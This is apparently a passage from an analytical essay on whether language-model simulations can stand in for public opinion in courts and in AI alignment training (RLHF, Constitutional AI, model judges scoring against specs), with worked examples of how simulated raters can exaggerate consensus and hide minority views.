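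Relying on predictions of public opinion could also change that opinion. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a Syracuse University professor who studies political campaigns. She worries that political leaders will learn from AI what the public thinks and then reflect it back to the public, so that something artificial shapes what people take to be real. The same could happen in law. If a court relied on a simulation to decide what "natural" means on a juice label, companies would label their drinks to fit the ruling, shoppers would get used to that meaning, and later models would learn from both.

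Juries, the law's main way of consulting the public, do more than report opinions. Jurors hear both sides, argue with each other and try to agree. They take an oath, and the judge can ask each of them in open court whether the verdict is theirs. A simulated respondent produces a rating from a short description and is not accountable for it. Arbel suggests comparing the reasons models generate with transcripts of jury deliberations, but few such transcripts exist because juries deliberate in secret.

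Courts let juries consider surveys as evidence even though survey respondents, like language models, don't deliberate or take responsibility for a verdict. Juries could consider a simulation in the same way if it were accurate enough to meet the rules of evidence. Using a simulation to keep a case from a jury would be much harder to defend, because model answers are so similar to one another that they can hide real disagreement among people.

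### Groups seen from outside

Some courts have judged sexual harassment from the viewpoint of a reasonable woman, as a federal appeals court did in *Ellison v. Brady* (1991). The purpose is to keep men's assumptions from deciding the case. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warned in 2025 that models may portray groups as outsiders see them, which would defeat that purpose. Much of the text that models learn from doesn't state its author's sex or race, while a great deal of it describes women or minorities from the outside. A model told to answer as a woman could draw on what men have written about women as well as on what women have written themselves. (Patel and colleagues' finding that default answers lean slightly toward some groups is a separate problem, since their models had no personas.)

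Arbel recommends comparing the answers of minority and majority personas, auditing the differences and checking them against real people, but concedes that accuracy falls quickly as a persona combines more identities, and that simulations can't replace contact with the groups themselves. A judge is an outsider to most groups too, so a persona might still raise a possibility that the judge had overlooked. For example, it might suggest how women see a case, though only women can confirm that they see it that way.

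### Old opinions and shared errors

A model trained on shipping news from the 1920s would have learned that tugs often had no radio, and its simulated tug owners would probably have found that acceptable. Hand argued that a whole trade can be behind the times. Arbel uses the term "democratic lag" for a similar problem, in which a model reflects the majority of the period its text comes from. Models are also most likely to miss unusual opinions. Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher whom Karpas also interviewed, says that models imitate average behavior well but reproduce outliers badly, although outliers often influence others and shift political opinion.

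Arbel suggests recording when each model's training data ends and avoiding subjects on which attitudes are changing fast. That date only partly shows how current a model's answers are, because the data also includes decades of older text. Surveys of people also become outdated. When the Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" claims in 2020, it relied on a survey about 25 years old, and a recent model might well have been more current. But anyone could see the date on that survey and discount it, whereas a model's answer mixes old and new opinions with no indication of which are which.

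If many courts relied on the same model, they would also share its mistakes. Suppose 60 percent of the public reads a clause one way and 40 percent the other. If fifty judges relied on their own sense of the language and divided as the public does, thirty would rule one way and twenty the other. Solan and colleagues recommend that judges treat such disagreement among courts as evidence that a clause is ambiguous. But if the fifty judges instead consulted a model that always gave the majority reading, they might all rule the same way, and later courts would see no sign of ambiguity.

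Precedent can spread a mistake much as a shared model can, since lower courts have to follow a higher court that misjudged public opinion. Once someone finds an error in a shared model, every court can learn of it at once, while the separate biases of hundreds of judges are hard to find and harder to correct. But finding the model's error still requires a survey of real people. Consulting several models is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because they may all make the same mistake. In Hoffman's test, all six models were wrong about the same five contracts.

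## Model judgments in place of human raters when AI systems are trained

AI developers already use model judgments routinely to train new models, though courts have barely begun to consider such judgments as evidence. Much of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, depends on what people find acceptable. A developer may need to know which of two answers is better, whether an answer follows a written principle, or how often a finished model misbehaves in tests. Models now make many of these judgments in place of people, and their errors can affect everyone who uses the resulting system.

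### How a model takes over the rating

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices and turn its predictions into scores. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022, replacing human raters with a model for judgments about harmfulness. The constitution is a list of principles in ordinary language, and the method has two stages:

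1. The model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply, criticizes its own answer in light of a principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The improved model writes two answers to each prompt. A model then reads both, together with an instruction such as to choose the less harmful one, and assigns each a probability of being the better answer. These probabilities replace the human choices in training the reward model.

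The second stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. People still wrote the principles, and in the 2022 version they still rated helpfulness.

AI feedback is cheap, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that it is also more transparent than human feedback, because the public can read and debate a list of principles but can't see why crowdworkers chose one answer over another. The principles themselves are more transparent, but how a model decides which of two answers about abortion is more "respectful" is about as hard to inspect as a crowdworker's choice.

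In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles for its model, Claude, with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions on the results. Anthropic still uses human feedback as well. An Anthropic text reposted by MarketNews says that most of the alignment training for Claude 4, from 2025, was ordinary human feedback on chats.

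OpenAI uses a model to score how well responses follow its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts, each with a short note on what would count as following the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking uses the Spec and the note to score a model's response from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the response passes if the median score is 6 or 7. To check the notes, people labeled invented responses as compliant or not, and the researchers reviewed any case in which the grader's judgment differed from the label. This check tests whether the grader applies the Spec as OpenAI intends, not whether the public would approve of the response.

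GPT-5 Thinking itself had the highest pass rate, 89 percent, while the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent. *PromptOps* (2026) lists three known biases of model judges: they prefer answers from their own model family, prefer longer answers, and are sensitive to the order of the answers. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no sign that judges favored their own family, and a two-point difference on 596 prompts could be due to chance.

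### What training does to a 60–40 split

Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to lie to a dying relative. Answer A says that such a lie can be kind, and answer B says that the relative deserves the truth. Developers commonly turn preferences between answers into rewards with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* are the rewards and *p* is the share of raters who prefer A:

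*p* = exp(*r<sub>A</sub>*) / [exp(*r<sub>A</sub>*) + exp(*r<sub>B</sub>*)]

Solving for the difference between the rewards gives

*r<sub>A</sub>* − *r<sub>B</sub>* = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

If 60 percent of people prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If simulated raters choose A 95 percent of the time, the gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, about seven times as large.

The larger gap is harder for B to overcome with other qualities. Suppose B is clearer, and its clarity adds 1 point of reward. B would score 0.59 higher than A with the human gap, but 1.94 lower with the simulated gap. Training on the simulated ratings would then favor the less clear answer because the simulated raters overstated how many people agree with it.

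Training also affects how often the model gives each answer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behavior, with a weight β. If A and B were equally likely at the start, the best possible policy under this penalty gives A over B with odds of

[*p*/(1 − *p*)]<sup>1/β</sup>

| Weight of the penalty (β) | How often the model gives A, trained on 60% | How often the model gives A, trained on 95% |
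|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | Almost always |

With a weak penalty, training on even accurate human ratings can nearly eliminate the answer that 40 percent of people prefer. Training on simulated ratings does so under a stronger penalty too, and it also hides the disagreement from the developer. A developer who saw the 60–40 split might train the model to present both views, but would have little reason to if the simulated raters split 95–5.

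The formula also assigns each answer the same reward for everyone. A 60–40 split could mean that most people barely care, or that two groups strongly disagree. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people in 19 countries wrote and rated criteria for good answers to contested prompts. Scores based on those criteria agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 percent of answer pairs, but predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60 percent of the time.

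In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that a model's ratings were overconfident when it reasoned before choosing between answers. Its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 40 and 60 percent. This caps the reward gap between answers at 0.41, which is right for a 60–40 split in opinion but would also treat a question on which 95 percent of people agree as contested. Since models describe a split in opinion better than they reproduce it, a developer could instead ask the model what share of people would prefer each answer.

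### Moral judgments in clear and contested cases

In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95, and discussed when models might replace participants in psychology. In a reply, Jacqueline Harding and colleagues argued that human participants remain indispensable. The correlation is also less informative than it looks, because if some scenarios describe kindness and others describe murder, a model can achieve a high correlation by telling the two apart and still misjudge many cases in between.

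Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where strangers judge whether someone behaved badly. To make models less likely to recall the original posts, they had a model rewrite each story and kept only the versions it no longer identified as coming from the forum. They then asked each model for as many judgments as there were human ones, about 32 per dilemma, and compared the shares of human and model judgments that the behavior was acceptable.

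The best individual models missed the human share by 25 points on average, and a panel that mixed answers from all the models missed by 22. Persona prompts did slightly worse than the best models without personas. The models did well when nearly all the commenters agreed, but the GPT models missed by about 34 points when the commenters were evenly split. Chance explains some of that error, since two samples of 32 people from an evenly split public would differ by about 10 points on average. When commenters were evenly split, the models often settled on one judgment, usually that the behavior was acceptable. Reddit commenters don't represent the general public, but *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found the same pattern in decisions about who should receive a donated organ. Models matched people in clear cases but diverged sharply from them in contested ones.

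The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Ten values, led by autonomy, accounted for 81.6 percent of the values in the models' reasons, while people's ten most common values accounted for 35.2 percent of those in theirs. When Russo and colleagues prompted the models with values that people often raised on the same topic, the match with human judgments improved by 64 percent. But this method requires explanations from real people.

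A model can agree with the majority's verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models judged 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each agreed with the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of the cases. For everyday wrongs, the researchers also recorded which principles each person or model cited, such as harm or promise-keeping, and measured the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.69 between those three models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between people and all the models tested. A model that calls a broken promise wrong because it was disrespectful may excuse one that someone broke politely. The human baseline was small, however, with three people from a pool of five judging each case.

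Model judges can differ greatly in how often they agree with human experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared each of 100 pairs of research plans. GPT-5 Thinking agreed with the experts' majority 75 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50 percent. Training a new model on one judge's ratings would therefore give a different result from training it on the other's.

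Some evidence is more favorable to models. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) had people and models answer questions about the reasoning in court opinions and dissents, with "uncertain" as an option. Models chose "uncertain" more often on questions where the human annotators agreed less. Most disagreements between models and people came from a model declining to commit rather than from opposite readings. A training process that forces a model judge to choose between two options would discard this signal, so developers could let the model abstain and send those comparisons to people.

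### Asking people to write the principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried letting the public write a constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, who cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, the researchers had 275 statements.

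They sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted and scored each statement by group-aware consensus:

GAC = *P*(agree | group 1) × *P*(agree | group 2)

Suppose one group makes up 70 percent of the participants, and 90 percent of that group supports a statement, while half of the other group does. Overall support is 78 percent, which would win an ordinary vote. But the consensus score is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, below the 0.723 that a statement needed to get into the constitution.

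*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes this process as a kind of majority rule, but by leaving out contested matters, the formula protects minorities better than that description suggests. A statement that both groups support equally needs about 85 percent support in each to be included. Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict, so the public had no say in many of the hardest cases.

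The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's principles and the other using Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions tested and did about as well in mathematics. However, a model that behaves as the public wants can be a worse simulated respondent. This model's answers to opinion polls matched those of every American political group less well than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with the public's wish for impartiality.

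Other projects ask people for their reasons. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) build constitutions from people's stated reasons and values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested a method for combining the values of 500 Americans on divisive topics. Of the 500, 89.1 percent felt well represented, which is evidence of legitimacy that simulated participants could not have provided.

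A developer who condenses human input can still lose minority views. Hitzig and colleagues released a full version of their data, with about 15 criteria per prompt, and a core version, with up to four per prompt that don't conflict. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version has one criterion for avoiding religious commentary and another for including Islamic context, but the core version has neither. The researchers acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

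### A reasonable person standard for AI

Developers could also train models to do what a reasonable person would do, instead of what most raters prefer. Rane (2024) argues in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that this should be an explicit goal, because the law already uses the standard to judge the human conduct that models imitate. Developers would then consider what kind of mistakes a model makes as well as how many, since people can understand and work around reasonable mistakes.

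Rewarding a model for doing what most people do would teach it the wrong standard, since, as Rane points out, the average person may occasionally text while driving. Developers would need to ask people what is reasonable. Simulated raters may be a poor substitute, because the models' answers on immigration detention were far from people's.

Turning reasonableness into a reward is also difficult. Rane describes a 1983 case in which a Nevada trial judge told jurors that proof beyond a reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's supreme court reversed the decision because it considered reasonable doubt inherently qualitative. Rane doubts that a few numerical measures can capture reasonable behavior and recommends studying people and models in more depth. Reinforcement learning still requires a numerical reward, so a developer would have to decide how much of the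 standard to leave out.

The reasonable person standard might be easier to apply to how people understand a model's statements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for false information that its chatbot had given a customer. Rane argues that such cases depend on how a reasonable person would interpret the chatbot's words, since nobody can establish what the chatbot meant. An airline could test this before launch by showing customers sample replies and asking what they think the airline has promised.

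Local conditions also affect what is reasonable. Rane gives the example of an American system that searches drone footage of African parks for poachers. It might flag a farmer who shoots a predator to protect livestock on land next to the park. Simulated raters trained mostly on American text could make the same mistake.

### Consulting a model about values it learned in training

Suppose a developer's constitution gives privacy a high priority. A model ranks thousands of answers by how well they follow that principle, and its successor learns from the rankings. Someone then uses the successor to simulate a thousand survey respondents and finds that 90 percent oppose sharing customer data with the police. Some of that opposition may reflect the views of the public whose writing the model learned from, but some may reflect the constitution, so the developer could not cite the result as independent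 evidence that the public supports its privacy principle.

The experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that this can happen. They asked both models about principles that appeared only in the public's constitution. The model trained on that constitution tended to agree with those principles, while the other tended to disagree or decline to judge. The models were otherwise identical, so the difference came from the constitution.

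OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's Model Spec with public opinion. About 1,000 people ranked four answers to each prompt, and GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The people agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time, with the largest gaps on political and sexual content and on criticism of pseudoscience. But OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec's text. To find out how much, people who had never seen the model's rankings could apply the Spec to the same answers.

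OpenAI also tried having a model propose changes to the Spec and test them against the participants' rankings. A researcher working from the same data noticed that participants would want the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation. The automated method missed this preference. OpenAI didn't ask the participants about the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would have approved.

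Anthropic asked earlier Claude models and outside experts for input on the new constitution. *Claude's Constitution*, a third-party summary, reports that the Claude models tested consistently endorsed its emphasis on honesty. Their endorsement is weak evidence that the principle is right or popular, because Anthropic trains Claude on the document. In its own *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic also promises to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, out of concern for its possible interests. Claude's feedback can serve that purpose without representing public opinion.

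Agreement between models from different companies is not an independent check. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the three leading models came from three developers and gave the same verdict 91 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent agreement among the human annotators. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* estimates that on one set of subjective ratings, a group of model judges, taken together, left about 80 percent of the variation in human ratings unexplained. Further training made the judges use more of the rating scale but didn't bring their pattern of ratings closer to people's.

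Comparing a model with its base version can show what post-training changed, but not which version is closer to the public's views. Researchers could run a sharper test by asking both of Huang and colleagues' models what share of Americans agree with each principle. The true share is the same whichever model they ask, so a consistent difference between the answers would show that training on a constitution affects a model's estimates of public opinion.

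An independent check of accuracy requires answers from people whom the developer didn't select and who don't see the model's answers first. The researchers should record the model's predictions before they collect the human answers, include contested questions, and compare the full distribution of answers rather than only the majority answer. People should also be able to reject all the options, since a model may have written them all. Developers could run this check regularly by sending such people a random sample of the comparisons used in training.
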